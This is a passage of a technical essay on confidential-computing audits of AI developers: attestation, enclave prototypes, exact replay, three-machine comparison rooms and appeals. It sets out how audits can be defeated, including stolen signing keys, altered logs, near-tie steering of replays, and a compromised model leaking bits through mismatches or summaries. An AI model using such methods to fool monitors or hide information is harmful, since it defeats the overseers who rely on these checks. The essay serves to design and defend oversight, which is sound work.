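| Starts a scaffold without the search tool | M differs from the reference value |
| Swaps the weights on disk | The hash tree, when the model loads |
| Lowers the budget in the configuration file | The file's hash is no longer C |
| Resends the report from an earlier run | The random number is wrong |
| Imitates an enclave with ordinary software | The signature does not trace back to the chipmaker |
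| Changes YES to NO after the run | The signature on the result fails |
| Deletes incriminating logs before the audit | Nothing in the attestation |
| Plants text that misleads the agent | Nothing in the attestation |

The signature matters because the developer being audited runs the machine. In Nguyen and Husain's simulation, the program that runs the agent also compares the hashes, without a signed report. That is enough when an organisation checks its own agents, but in an audit the developer could alter that program to approve any agent.

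In the last two rows, the agreed agent runs as agreed but may still give the wrong answer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Trusted hardware can prove that the report came from a particular website, but not that it was raining. Similarly, it can prove that logs came from a developer, but not that they are accurate. The proof would also be valid if the agent read accurate logs and overlooked the evidence in them.

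### The Attestable Audits prototype

*Attestable Audits*, by researchers at Cambridge, came closest in 2025 to running the whole sequence for an AI audit, though it used fixed tests instead of an agent. It is designed to let a company prove a model's benchmark scores without revealing the model, while the auditor keeps the test questions secret.

The protocol has three stages. In the first, which is optional, an enclave compresses the model and signs the hashes of the original and compressed versions, so that others can accept the two as versions of the same model. In the second stage, the audit, an enclave generates a key pair, which the company and the auditor use to send in the encrypted model and tests. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, releases one combined result and publishes an attestation in a transparency log. In the third stage, when a member of the public uses the model,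 another enclave checks that the model's hash matches the audited one and signs each answer together with the audit result.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, in an Amazon Nitro enclave. These enclaves could not use graphics chips, so the researchers compressed the model to 4 bits per weight and ran it on four ordinary processor cores. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering exam questions, summaries and responses to toxic messages. For comparison, they ran the compressed model outside an enclave and the 16-bit version on a graphics chip.

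| | Enclave | Same number of cores, no enclave | Graphics chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave slowed the model by about 10%, but it needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour. Most of the gap with the GPU came from using CPUs, and most of the lost accuracy probably came from compressing the model. The paper reports a cost 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that ratio matches the CPUs without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). With the enclave, the cost works out to about 48 times that of the GPU.

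An auditing agent could not work at that speed. The prototype would generate fewer than 500,000 tokens in the 72 hours that the sample configuration allows.

The published pseudocode also leaves the result unsigned. According to the text, the attestation binds the result to the model and the tests, but in the pseudocode the enclave signs only the hashes of the model and tests and publishes the result separately. If an implementation copied the pseudocode, somebody could replace the score without invalidating the signature. To prevent this, the enclave also signs the answer in the formula for the audit result above.

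Newer hardware has removed most of the slowdown. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight graphics chips that support confidential computing. Confidential computing made ordinary use of the model 6.7% slower. With a tool that reads the model's activations, the slowdown was 33% to 38%.

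The difference comes from the encrypted link between the processor and the graphics chips. Normally, the processor can trigger a recorded sequence of operations with a single instruction. The activation tool prevents this, so hundreds of instructions have to cross the link for each token. An auditing agent would slow down in the same way if the two sides added a detector that checks its activations for signs of a backdoor. If cost rises in proportion to time, a run that costs $240 without an enclave would cost about $256 in an enclave without the detector and up to $331 with it.

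The graphics chips need attestation as well. In Meta's system, the enclave requests a signed report from each graphics chip, compares it with reference values from Nvidia, and shuts down if they differ. Bodea and colleagues include the hash of the graphics chip's report in the main report. Neither the developer nor the overseer can rebuild Nvidia's firmware from source, so both depend on Nvidia's reference values for it.

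### Attestation for agents

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* covers the case where a developer wants to keep an agent secret, but users want proof that a *guardrail*, a program that screens the agent's answers, ran. The enclave starts with a public program that contains the guardrail, and the hardware measures this program. The private agent loads afterwards, and all its inputs and outputs must pass through the measured program. Each answer comes with a signed report that covers the question and the answer.

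The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon enclaves. They altered a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100, and the answer in another 100, and the checks detected every change. Screening and answering took 25% to 38% longer than outside an enclave. Producing a report took about a tenth of a second. The enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour, compared with $0.0104 for a typical machine that could run the agent without an enclave.

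An audit could use the same arrangement to hide the overseer's questions from the developer, who would inspect only the public program that limits those questions. The hidden part has to be plain text, because hidden code might bypass the program meant to contain it. This prototype, like Rowstron's, sent its model calls to a commercial model over the internet, which an audit of confidential records could not allow.

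The guardrails were mediocre. One caught 54% of unsafe messages, and 41% of its warnings were false. The attestation reports were still valid, and the paper warns against advertising them as proof of safety. A report attesting that an auditing agent ran would also be valid if the agent missed half of all violations, so it should not be advertised as proof of safety either.

Bodea and colleagues' system, Omega, attests more of what shapes an agent's behaviour. Its final report covers the model, the agent's code, the rules it had to follow, the user's request and the result. Omega saves time by measuring the parts that rarely change once and reusing those measurements. Attesting the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6 and the agent 1.6, while each new request and result added about 0.2 seconds. The time saved matters little in a three-day audit, but a single report covering all the parts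 would simplify the overseer's check.

Omega also enforces limits while the agent runs. A separate program checks every tool call against written rules, which can restrict the tools, their inputs and the number of calls. For an audit, the rules could allow the agent to read three folders and open at most 50,000 files. The system records each call and decision in a protected log, which the user receives with the result. An overseer should not get the full log, since the file names alone could reveal secrets.

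Bodea and colleagues used software that searches for attacks on protocols to prove that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system that computed the result. The proof assumes that the hardware works, and it applies to the design, which is more complete than the prototype. The researchers tested the prototype without the hardware barrier meant to keep the agent away from the program that restrains it, and without the measured startup sequence.

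### Evaluators that one side cannot inspect

So far, both sides have been able to see the whole agent. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* considers a funding agency that uses a language model to help assess proposals. The agency keeps the model and its scoring guide secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them, but a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the same model for everyone. An overseer that uses a closed model to keep the developer from rehearsing for the audit has the same problem.

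In the proposed design, the agency first publishes a signed list of hashes, covering the approved model, scoring guide, prompt and software, in a transparency log. It cannot change the list later without leaving a trace. When a proposal arrives, the system hashes the original file, strips out hidden text and hashes the cleaned version. The enclave runs the model and signs a bundle:

E = (H_orig, H_can, H_I, H_O, M, A, τ, O),

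Bundle = E ‖ Sign_sk(E).

The bundle contains hashes of the original proposal (H_orig), the cleaned proposal (H_can), everything the model received, including its instructions (H_I), and the model's output O (H_O). It also contains the attestation report A and a timestamp τ from an outside authority. An appeals body can use the bundle to confirm, without needing to see the model, that the approved model assessed the file the applicant submitted and that nobody changed the scores afterwards. People still make the funding decision.

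Nobody has built the system, so there are no figures for its cost or reliability. Removing hidden text, which loses little in a grant proposal, would also transfer badly to an audit because an auditing agent has to see the raw files, as Rowstron argued. The enclave could flag suspicious text instead of deleting it.

A valid bundle does not show a rejected applicant that the model is fair, because a biased model that the agency approved would produce equally valid bundles. According to the paper, the agency would also have a conflict of interest if it maintained the list of approved hashes, so an independent body would be preferable. In an audit, the developer's signature on the list would serve a similar purpose, but the developer would be approving a model it had never seen.

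Imamura's scheme could give the developer some assurance about such a model. An enclave tests the secret component and signs a report that links its hash to the test results. For software, a second enclave compiles the source code and signs a report that links the source hash h_S to the measurement m_B of the finished program. If both reports contain the same h_S and the same build settings, and m_B equals the measurement M of the running enclave, then the running program came from the source code that passed the tests, even though the developer has seen neither. Weights are not compiled, so the test report is enough for them. Imamura has built only the testing part, which runs a security scanner on Python code in an Intel enclave.

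The overseer could have an enclave scan its closed model for backdoors and show the developer the attested result. But Imamura points out that whoever orders the tests can run many and disclose only the favourable ones. The Microsoft scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models of one kind. If an overseer prepared 20 such models and the scanner's misses were independent, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − (36/41)²⁰, or about 93%. The developer should therefore be the one to specify the scan, and should require the overseer to enter a model's hash in the transparency log before scanning it and to publish every result.

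## What each side still has to trust

An attestation report is only as reliable as the chip that signs it, the firmware on that chip and the room that houses it. Neither side can fully check these, so each has to trust some of them.

| Trusted item | What the developer risks if it fails | What the overseer risks if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | A hidden flaw that exposes its records | A hidden flaw that lets another agent pass as the agreed one |
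| Signing keys | Sending its records to a fake enclave | Accepting an answer from an agent that never ran |
| Firmware | A host that reads the enclave's memory | A host that forges reports |
| Whoever holds the machine | Theft of its records, if it does not hold the machine itself | A rigged audit, if the developer holds the machine |
| Build tools | Hidden code that leaks its records | Hidden code that overlooks violations |
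| Time source | An overseer that reuses an expired permission | A developer that runs a withdrawn version with a known flaw |

The time source is the easiest to do without, because the overseer can refuse to issue a ticket after the expiry date. Build tools are harder to do without, because if both sides use the same tampered compiler, it adds the same hidden code to both builds and their measurements still match.

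Signing keys are probably the hardest part to trust. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) points out that anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce valid reports for any software, even without a chip. The chip maker may also have a stake in the result. Nvidia is one of the companies that pledged to hire an external auditor, and if that auditor's agent ran on Nvidia's graphics chips, the developer would be vouching for its own hardware. Open designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra let outsiders study the security parts of a chip, and Gloria Z considers them the way forward, but chip manufacturing remains opaque.

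Firmware flaws are common but usually fixable. AMD (2026) released updates in February for flaws that its own staff and outside auditors had found in its server processors. A more serious flaw, called Fabricked, gave a malicious cloud host full access to an enclave's memory and let it forge attestation reports. Tom's Hardware reported that the attack needed no physical access and worked every time. An update protects only later audits. If researchers publish such a flaw in March, the overseer has to wonder whether the developer already knew of it during an audit in January. This is another reason to keep the hashed records in sealed storage, so that the two sides can repeat the audit.

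### Hardware the other side can touch

In 2025, researchers published attacks that let anyone with physical access to a machine defeat the encryption of an enclave's memory. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that two of them, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, exposed the contents of enclaves. On Intel's processors, an attacker could also extract the key that signs attestation reports. According to SecurityWeek, TEE.fail worked on the latest enclaves from Intel and AMD, and through them it broke the attestation of Nvidia's graphics chips.

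A developer that stole the signing key from its own machine could run a lenient agent, sign the result with that key, and give the overseer a report that passes every check.

The chip makers mostly declined to fix the problem. AMD plans no mitigations because its enclaves are not meant to withstand physical attacks (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025), which names three recent generations of its server processors to which the researchers had extended an earlier attack. Battering RAM's discoverers confirmed that no software or firmware update could remove the weakness, SecurityWeek reported, and Intel urged customers to guard their machines. Sakurai thinks waiting for more robust hardware is unrealistic. AMD has made at least one exception. In December 2025, as an extra precaution, it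 released fixes for another flaw that requires physical access (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

This position makes some sense for ordinary customers, who rent machines in a guarded data centre and mainly fear hostile software. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) concludes that these customers have to trust the place where the machine is kept. In an audit on the developer's premises, that place belongs to the party under suspicion. The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence in October that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research, but a developer attacking its own machine in its own building would leave little for outsiders to find.

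### A regulator's powers and a rival state's

Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, borrows a rule from cryptography for cheats who want to stay hidden. They will hold back if

(chance of detection) × (cost of getting caught) > (gain from cheating).

Suppose a company would gain $50 million by hiding a breach and lose $1 billion in fines and contracts if the breach came out. A 5% chance of detection would cancel the gain. A domestic regulator could plausibly reach 5% without perfect hardware. The company would need engineers to carry out the attack and managers to approve it, and any of them might talk. The regulator could also make tampering with an audit machine an offence, inspect the machine without warning, and question staff under oath. An enclave on the developer's premises may be good enough for such a regulator if it comes with seals, cameras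 and whistleblower protection.

Sanctions are much weaker between rival states. A state can practise the attack on a replica in a secret laboratory, as Cankaya notes, and use secrecy laws to silence the people involved. It may also have influence over a chip maker. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American, so China would have little reason to accept their signatures in an audit of an American laboratory. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any verification method that relies on features built into AI chips. The penalty is also uncertain, because a government may hesitate to abandon a treaty over a failed check that could have been a malfunction.

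### Where to put the machine

| Site | Who could tamper with the machine | Do the records leave the developer's building? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's premises | The developer | No |
| Overseer's premises | The overseer | Yes, encrypted |
| Commercial cloud | The cloud company, or a government that can compel it | Yes, encrypted |
| Jointly guarded room | Neither side alone, if the guards do their job | Not if the room is in the developer's building |

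Moving the machine to the overseer's premises shifts the risk to the developer, because the overseer could then physically attack it to read the developer's records. The overseer could also keep a copy of the encrypted records and wait for a flaw that exposes the key. Few developers would agree to this voluntarily, and a rival state would almost certainly refuse.

A commercial cloud puts the machine with a company that has no direct interest in the answer. But standard attestation shows what software started, without showing where. The developer could start the enclave on a machine in its own basement and claim that the machine belongs to the cloud company. Chip makers and researchers have proposed several remedies:

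- Intel's *Platform Ownership Endorsement* is a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, give it a default lifetime of five years, and the scheme has no built-in way to cancel it early. If the cloud company sold a machine after one year, the statement could remain valid for another four.
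- In Sakurai's design, any organisation can sign the identity numbers of its own chips and cancel a signature when a machine leaves its control. It covers Intel, AMD and Arm chips and adds about five milliseconds to an attestation check. Even a stolen signing key does not help an attacker imitate another machine, because the chip maker's certificate ties each key to one chip.
- AMD offers cloud companies a special signing key, which ties a report to the company. Sakurai doubts that other organisations can get one.
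- Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes a protocol that combines evidence from the chip maker with evidence from the data centre's operator.
- The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Its members visit machines in person and vote on each addition. Sakurai considers this costly, but it comes closest to what two distrustful parties need.

All of these methods assume that the owner guards its machines properly, and they help little if the owner is also the developer. Google, for example, develops AI models and runs a cloud, so an audit of Google would have to take place in somebody else's data centre.

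The fourth option is a room that both sides guard. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a mutually verified data centre for confidential computations, which they think states could have within a few years if they worked hard at it. Baker and colleagues also list small, mutually secured computing clusters as something that still needs building. Cankaya would put the room inside the developer's facility so the records never leave, but every such room is another place where secrets could leak. One shared centre would mean fewer rooms to guard, but each developer would have to send its records there.

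For a domestic audit, the cheapest site that neither side controls is probably one run by a cloud company with no ties to the developer, used together with a short-lived ownership certificate. Rival states would need the guarded room, and if they used a single enclave there, both would still depend on its chip maker.

### Separate machines and a split signal

Cankaya advises rival states to stop looking for a chip that both can trust. Each side would bring a machine that it trusts itself, a third party would bring another, and all three would do the same work in a closed room. Cankaya designed the system to check which computations a developer's AI chips have performed, but the room can run any program, and the draft mentions Rowstron's auditor as one possibility. An audit could work like this:

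1. The developer's records and the overseer's questions enter the room as light in an optical fibre. Devices on the line let light through in one direction only.
2. A splitter sends an identical copy of the signal to each machine. The simplest splitter consists of glass fibres fused together, which inspectors can examine under a microscope.
3. Each machine checks the records against the hashed file list and runs the agreed agent.
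4. More splitters copy each machine's output to the others. If all the outputs match, the answer may leave the room.
5. The answer passes through a gateway that belongs to the developer. The gateway turns the light into an electrical signal and back, and sends it at a fixed time, so the overseer's machine cannot hide information in the brightness or timing of the signal.
6. A final splitter returns a copy of the outgoing signal to the overseer's machine, which confirms that the gateway did not change the answer. Both sides receive the same signal.

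Both sides still have to trust the optical parts, the guards and the walls. The overseer trusts its own machine, so it no longer needs a chip maker's signature. The developer does not need to trust the overseer's machine, because nothing can leave the room unless the developer's machine has produced the same output.

The equipment could be fairly modest. If the agent needs eight graphics chips, three copies need 24, which is 0.24% of the chips in a 10,000-chip data centre. Cankaya wants verification to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

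The three machines might all need the same maker's AI chips, which would bring back the dependence on one company. To reduce that dependence, Cankaya pairs each side's fast chips with a small, simple computer that the side trusts. This computer gives the fast chips an input, withholds the output that another machine has claimed so that rigged chips cannot copy it, and then compares the two outputs itself. But if all three sets of chips share a flaw that produces the same wrong output for a certain input, the comparison will not reveal it. The sides should therefore use chips from different makers, or recompute the results on ordinary processors.

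Requiring all three outputs to match also means that any one machine can block an answer. A developer in breach could program its machine to output NO whatever the agent found, so the audit would end in a mismatch instead of a YES. The agreement therefore has to treat a mismatch as grounds for investigation. Mismatches can also happen by accident, such as when a cosmic ray flips a bit, so Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to measure how often they do.

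Deliberate mismatches can also leak secrets. The overseer's machine can send out one bit by choosing whether to cause one. If outsiders could see when the mismatch occurred, the timing alone could carry nearly 16 bits in an audit with a comparison after each of 50,000 tool calls. The room should therefore reveal a mismatch only at the scheduled end of the audit, and the agreement should limit how many mismatches it tolerates.

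After the audit, the overseer's machine still contains the developer's secrets. Cankaya describes a way to erase such a machine verifiably by filling all its memory with random data and then requesting randomly chosen pieces of that data. If the machine still holds other data, it will not have room for all the random data. This process would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of AI servers and hours for their solid-state drives. But the drives may have spare capacity that the method cannot reach, so a cautious developer would insist on destroying them.

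Another part of Cankaya's design could help with missing records. Devices called *network taps* would hash all the traffic entering and leaving a group of the developer's chips, and only the hashes would leave the building. If the overseer later asked for the data behind a hash, the developer would have to produce that data or fail the check. If the graders ran on a separate group of chips from the model in training, a tap between the groups could replace the logging program that an audit of grader inputs would otherwise need. Monitoring training is harder than monitoring everyday use, though, because many more chips exchange data.

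Engineers have built many of the parts, but nobody has built the whole system. Cankaya's draft leaves open how to install the machines securely, how to supply their power, and who should control the device that sends the data into the room.

### Why the same agent can give different answers

The comparison and replay both require honest machines to produce the same output. Replay could protect the overseer even when the audit ran in a single enclave. A developer with a stolen signing key can sign any answer, but with replay it would also need a record of the run that matches what someone else gets by running the agreed model on the same files.

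Machines that haven't been tampered with often produce slightly different results because the order in which they add numbers affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. If it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds to 100 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101. A language model adds billions of numbers, and different chips and programs group them differently.

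The resulting differences are usually tiny. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured them in a model that turns text into lists of numbers. Changing the batch size shifted the numbers by at most about 0.0000001 in a 32-bit format and 0.0001 in a 16-bit format, but by up to 0.03 in one 8-bit format that adjusts to the other texts in the batch.

A tiny difference can still change the course of an audit, because one changed token affects everything after it. Suppose the auditing agent is choosing which folder to search next. On one machine, the model gives "graders" a probability of 40.01% and "rl_logs" 39.99%. On another, rounding reverses the order. The first copy opens the grader code and finds that a grader receives the written reasoning, while the second spends the rest of its budget on clean logs.

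In a long run, rounding is likely to change at least one token. If rounding changes one token in a million, and the agent writes two million tokens, the chance of at least one change is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^2,000,000, or about 86%.

Comparing only the final answers would not solve the problem. If the agent finds a real breach in 60% of runs, and the three copies take independent paths, the chance that they all give the same verdict is 0.6³ + 0.4³ = 28%. In the other 72% of audits, the verdicts would differ even if nobody had tampered with the machines, and each side could accuse the other of tampering.

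### Replay with a tolerance

The two sides can replay the run one token at a time so that an early difference between the copies doesn't affect the rest. They give the model the recorded text up to a certain point, look at its next token, and then continue from the recorded token even if the model produced a different one. The model can also process a long stretch of recorded text at once, which is much faster than generating it again. Cankaya cites DiFR, a 2025 method that replays text this way to check, for example, whether somebody ran a more heavily compressed version of the model.

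The two sides then have to decide how many differences to accept. Suppose a replay differs from the record on 2% of tokens when the record is honest, and on 10% when the text came from a substituted model. These rates are illustrative, and the sides would have to measure the real ones. If they check 300 tokens and reject the record when more than 15 differ, they will wrongly reject about 0.04% of honest records and wrongly accept about 0.1% of substituted ones.

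Limiting how many tokens may differ from the replay works well enough for detecting a different model, but poorly for small edits. An honest record of 300 tokens would have about six differences, so the developer could usually change several more without crossing the limit. One change may be enough if it turns YES into NO or sends the agent to another folder. A better rule would accept a different token only where the replay gives both tokens almost equal probabilities. The developer could still choose between them at every near-tie, and might steer the agent away from the evidence over a long run.

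### Exact replay

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of these differences are avoidable. Language models ran on rented Nvidia chips with ordinary software, and repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as five things stayed the same:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights, in the same number format
- the way the chips divided the model among themselves
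- the software versions
- the batch size

Different chips of the same type gave identical results, but changing the software could make a large difference. The model's intermediate numbers differed by 1% to 5% between two versions of Nvidia's programming toolkit. The only true randomness came from a few programs for compressed models that add partial results in whatever order they arrive. Among the large models Cankaya tested, only Kimi-K2-Thinking had this problem.

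The sample configuration for the written-reasoning audit fixes the chip type, number format and batch size. For exact replay, it would also have to fix how the model is split across the eight chips, and the two sides would have to check that the hashed software includes the programs that do the arithmetic. They should rule out any program that adds numbers in random order.

The overseer may not have, or trust, the same type of chip, so Cankaya wrote software that imitates the rounding of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor. For one kind of component in a small model, Qwen3-4B, the software reproduced every number on all four chip types. For another, more complicated kind, it matched all 71 million numbers compared. The most capable models mostly use a different design, which the software does not yet cover, although Cankaya expects it could. The work did not cover training,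 where additions in random order are more common.

| Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay with a tolerance | One fast reading of the recorded text | Small edits can pass |
| Same type of chip and recorded settings | No slowdown | Both sides depend on that chip |
| Software whose results do not depend on batch size | About 20% less output in a 2025 version; DeepSeek reports little loss for its own | Different chips can still disagree |
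| Imitating the chip on ordinary processors | At least ten times the computation | Cankaya has shown it only for a small model |

Cankaya reduces the work of imitation by checking random samples. Checking 3,200 samples gives a 96% chance of detecting a developer that misreports 0.1% of its records. This suits a company that handles millions of requests, where a few false records may not matter, but not an auditing agent, where a single false step can determine the answer. If the developer altered one of 50,000 steps, checking 3,000 of them would have only a 6% chance of finding it. The sides should therefore replay the whole run.

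That seems practical. A model that uses 100 billion of its weights for each token needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so a run of 200 million tokens needs about 4 × 10¹⁹. One current server processor would take about 29 days at the speed Cankaya assumes. If imitating the chip multiplies the work by ten, 100 processors would take about three days. The actual time would be longer, because this estimate leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text.

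The two sides could combine exact replay with the separate machines. One machine would run the agent on fast chips and record every token and tool result. The other two would replay the record on ordinary processors from different makers, and the room would release the answer only if every token matched. If a token didn't match, the replay would show the step where their results differed, and the third party's machine could help determine which of the other two was wrong.

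## Disputes over the mandate and who settles them

Some disputes are about the mandate, such as whether the agent should have opened a particular folder, or whether imitating an older model counts as training on written reasoning. A replay cannot settle these disputes, and the signed configuration can settle only part of each.

| Dispute | What the configuration can settle | What it leaves open |
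|---|---|---|
| The sides cannot agree on a question or a model | Nothing, because nobody has signed it | Whether an audit happens at all |
| The agent finds a lead outside its scope | The agent may not follow it | Whether the developer has to widen the scope |
| The developer's server does not return a file | How many missing files the audit tolerates | Whether a disk failed or the developer refused |
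| The budget runs out | The agent may not answer NO | Whether it gets more |
| Someone withdraws or replaces the model | No unsigned model may run | Whether the audit waits, stops or starts again |
| The developer contests a finding | The wording the agent had to apply | Whether the agent applied it correctly |
| The developer says the agent exceeded its mandate | Which folders and outputs the sides allowed | Whether the finding still counts |

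### Deadlock before the run

The overseer may want the audit to ask about imitation of older models, and the developer may refuse. Or the overseer may want the auditing agent to use a closed model so that the developer cannot rehearse, while the developer insists on open weights. Until both have signed, they have no agreed configuration to consult, so the side that minds less about having no audit, usually the developer in a voluntary scheme, can wait.

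Repeat audits raise a similar problem. The two sides might agree that last year's configuration stays valid until they sign a new one. That avoids a gap, but it lets whichever side prefers the old terms block new ones. A developer that had learned how to fool last year's model would object to every proposed replacement. The sides could instead keep the question and the permitted outputs in force but have the approval of the model expire each year.

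### Interruptions during the run

Suppose the agent reads a grader's settings and learns that the grader took its input from a folder called "shared_eval", which is not one of the three folders the agent may read. The scaffold blocks the agent from opening it, so the agent will probably answer CANNOT TELL. The overseer sees only that answer and doesn't know that access to one more folder might have resolved the question.

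The sides could add "evidence outside the permitted folders" to the three reasons the agent may give for CANNOT TELL, which would raise the maximum leak per question from 2.3 to 2.6 bits. The enclave would send the name of the required folder only to the developer, who could then sign an extension or refuse and accept the consequence the agreement sets for refusing. The sides have to set that consequence before any folder is requested, because afterwards the developer knows what is in the folder and the overseer does not.

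A tool call can also fail because the developer's server does not return a file. The signed file list and the hash chain prove that the agent asked for a listed file and did not get it, but not whether the developer withheld it deliberately. A rule that tolerated five lost files out of 50,000 would let a developer withhold the one that mattered. It is safer to have the developer copy the whole encrypted collection, before it sees the questions, into storage it no longer controls. This is impossible for live systems, so the sides would need a deadline for restoring access.

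The model itself may refuse to continue. Many commercial models decline some requests about cyberattacks or dangerous pathogens. A developer's training tasks may include both, so the acceptance test should include some of this material.

When the budget runs out, the overseer may accuse the developer of padding its logs, while the developer may say that its logs have always looked like that. They can avoid this argument by having the developer declare the size of its collection before signing and raising the ceiling in proportion if it hands over more. If the developer declared 50,000 files of 4,000 tokens each and delivered twice as much text, a ceiling of 200 million tokens would become 400 million.

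If both sides already have copies of an open-weight model's weights, the model can still finish an audit after its maker withdraws it. The owner of a closed model can stop supplying it, and the configuration then forbids any substitute. The two sides would solve this by signing a tested reserve model in advance. If a better model comes out, the agreed one still runs. The overseer will want to use the new model, but the developer can fairly object that it never agreed to be searched by it. The sides should decide beforehand whether newer models may reread the sealed records, and for how many years.

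### A claim that the agent went too far

After the run, the developer can read the log of tool calls and may find, for example, that the agent opened 300 files about an unreleased training method. If the files were in a permitted folder, the developer loses the dispute because the mandate's wording allowed the access, although it may argue that the files had nothing to do with graders. The practical harm is small because the overseer received one of a few fixed answers and none of the files' contents.

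A bug in the scaffold could also let the agent into a forbidden folder. Discarding any resulting finding, though seemingly fair, would give a developer in breach a reason to lure the agent into one, for example with a file link that the scaffold handles badly.

If a bug lets the agent read a folder outside its mandate, the developer and overseer could test whether that changed its answer. They would fix the bug, block the folder, erase the agent's memory and run it again on the same sealed records. If several reruns answer YES and cite an entry from a permitted folder, the overstep made no difference. A human inspector could not forget the folder's contents and search again. Courts that exclude improperly obtained evidence often have to guess what investigators would have found without it.

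### An appeal inside the enclave

Most contested findings will be about whether the agent was right. The builders of the auditor-in-a-box prototype propose an appeals procedure for false alarms:

1. The enclave flags something, and the flagged party gets a fixed time to respond.
2. That party submits either new evidence or a revised question that it expects the other side to accept as equivalent, and whose answer should confirm its account.
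3. A model inside the enclave judges the submission under prompts that both parties signed. The flagged party therefore cannot use the appeal to send data out, and the other party cannot use it to widen the scope.
4. The enclave writes the outcome to a public ledger, to which it can add entries but from which nobody can delete them.

Suppose the agent answers YES because a log shows a grader reading M's reasoning, and the developer says it threw that run's weights away. The developer could submit the record of their deletion or propose the question "Did any score from this run change weights that became part of M?"

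The procedure relies on the wrongly flagged party's incentive to clear itself. The builders argue that if an alarm is false, some fact makes it false, and the flagged party can produce that fact, while a party in breach has no such fact to produce. They conclude that the procedure can resolve practically any dispute, so it is acceptable for the auditor to be oversensitive.

The claim holds for many ordinary errors, such as a script that mistakes a dashboard for a grader. It fails in at least four kinds of case:

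- *The evidence no longer exists.* If a disk failure destroyed a week of logs and the agent reports SUSPECTED TAMPERING, an innocent developer may have nothing to show.
- *The developer has to prove that something never happened.* If the agent suspects an undisclosed training run, the developer's own records cannot prove that there was none, for the reason Zhao gives about completeness.
- *The dispute is about meaning.* If the grader read a summary of the reasoning and the wording does not cover summaries, no fact can clear or convict the developer. A revised question would help, but agreeing on one means negotiating the mandate again when both sides know which wording favours them.
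- *The judge repeats the mistake.* A model that misread the training code may misread the explanation too. A different model should hear the appeal.

A developer in breach may also submit evidence, because it can forge a deletion record after learning of the alarm. The appeal should therefore accept only files on the original signed list or records written by someone the developer does not control. This rule would exclude some innocent developers' best evidence, such as an email nobody thought to list, so a human arbiter might have to consider late evidence.

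The number of appeals allowed strongly affects how many breaches end in a standing alarm. In the earlier example, the agent misses 5% of breaches and half of its alarms are false. If an innocent developer wins an appeal 90% of the time and a guilty one 10% of the time, then after one appeal each, only 10% of the remaining alarms are false, and the share of breaches that end in a standing alarm falls from 95% to about 86%. If each developer may appeal five times and the attempts are independent, that share falls to 56%, because a guilty developer has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of winning at least once.

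The ledger is meant to expose repeated attempts to find a loophole. It records rejected questions as well as appeals filed, won and lost. A party looking for a loophole would have many failures on record, while an honest party would have only an occasional correction. The ledger doesn't limit the number of attempts, so the sides also need a cap on them.

When an appeal succeeds, a language model in the enclave adds a summary of a few words, such as a note that someone corrected a misspelled name. This summary can also leak information. If a compromised model could choose any five words from a vocabulary of 2,000, the summary could carry about 55 bits, far more than the answer itself. For an audit, it would be safer to have the model choose from a list of eight standard reasons, which could carry only 3 bits.

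An appeal can prevent a leak by false alarm only if it is decided before the overseer learns of the alarm. The enclave could notify only the developer at first, then release one final answer after the appeal, on a date fixed in advance. But this would give a developer in breach an early warning, and time to destroy records outside the sealed collection or pressure staff who might talk. A domestic regulator that relies on witnesses may reasonably prefer to learn of the alarm at once.

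The procedure also doesn't cover missed breaches. An overseer that doubts a NO cannot point to evidence it has never seen. The two sides could allow the overseer a fixed number of reruns with another model on the approved list, and combine the results under the rules for repeated runs.

### Who can compel access

How a deadlock ends depends mostly on what the overseer can do if the developer refuses.

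The European Commission has the strongest powers of the bodies compared here. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose AI models and demand access to them, including source code. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

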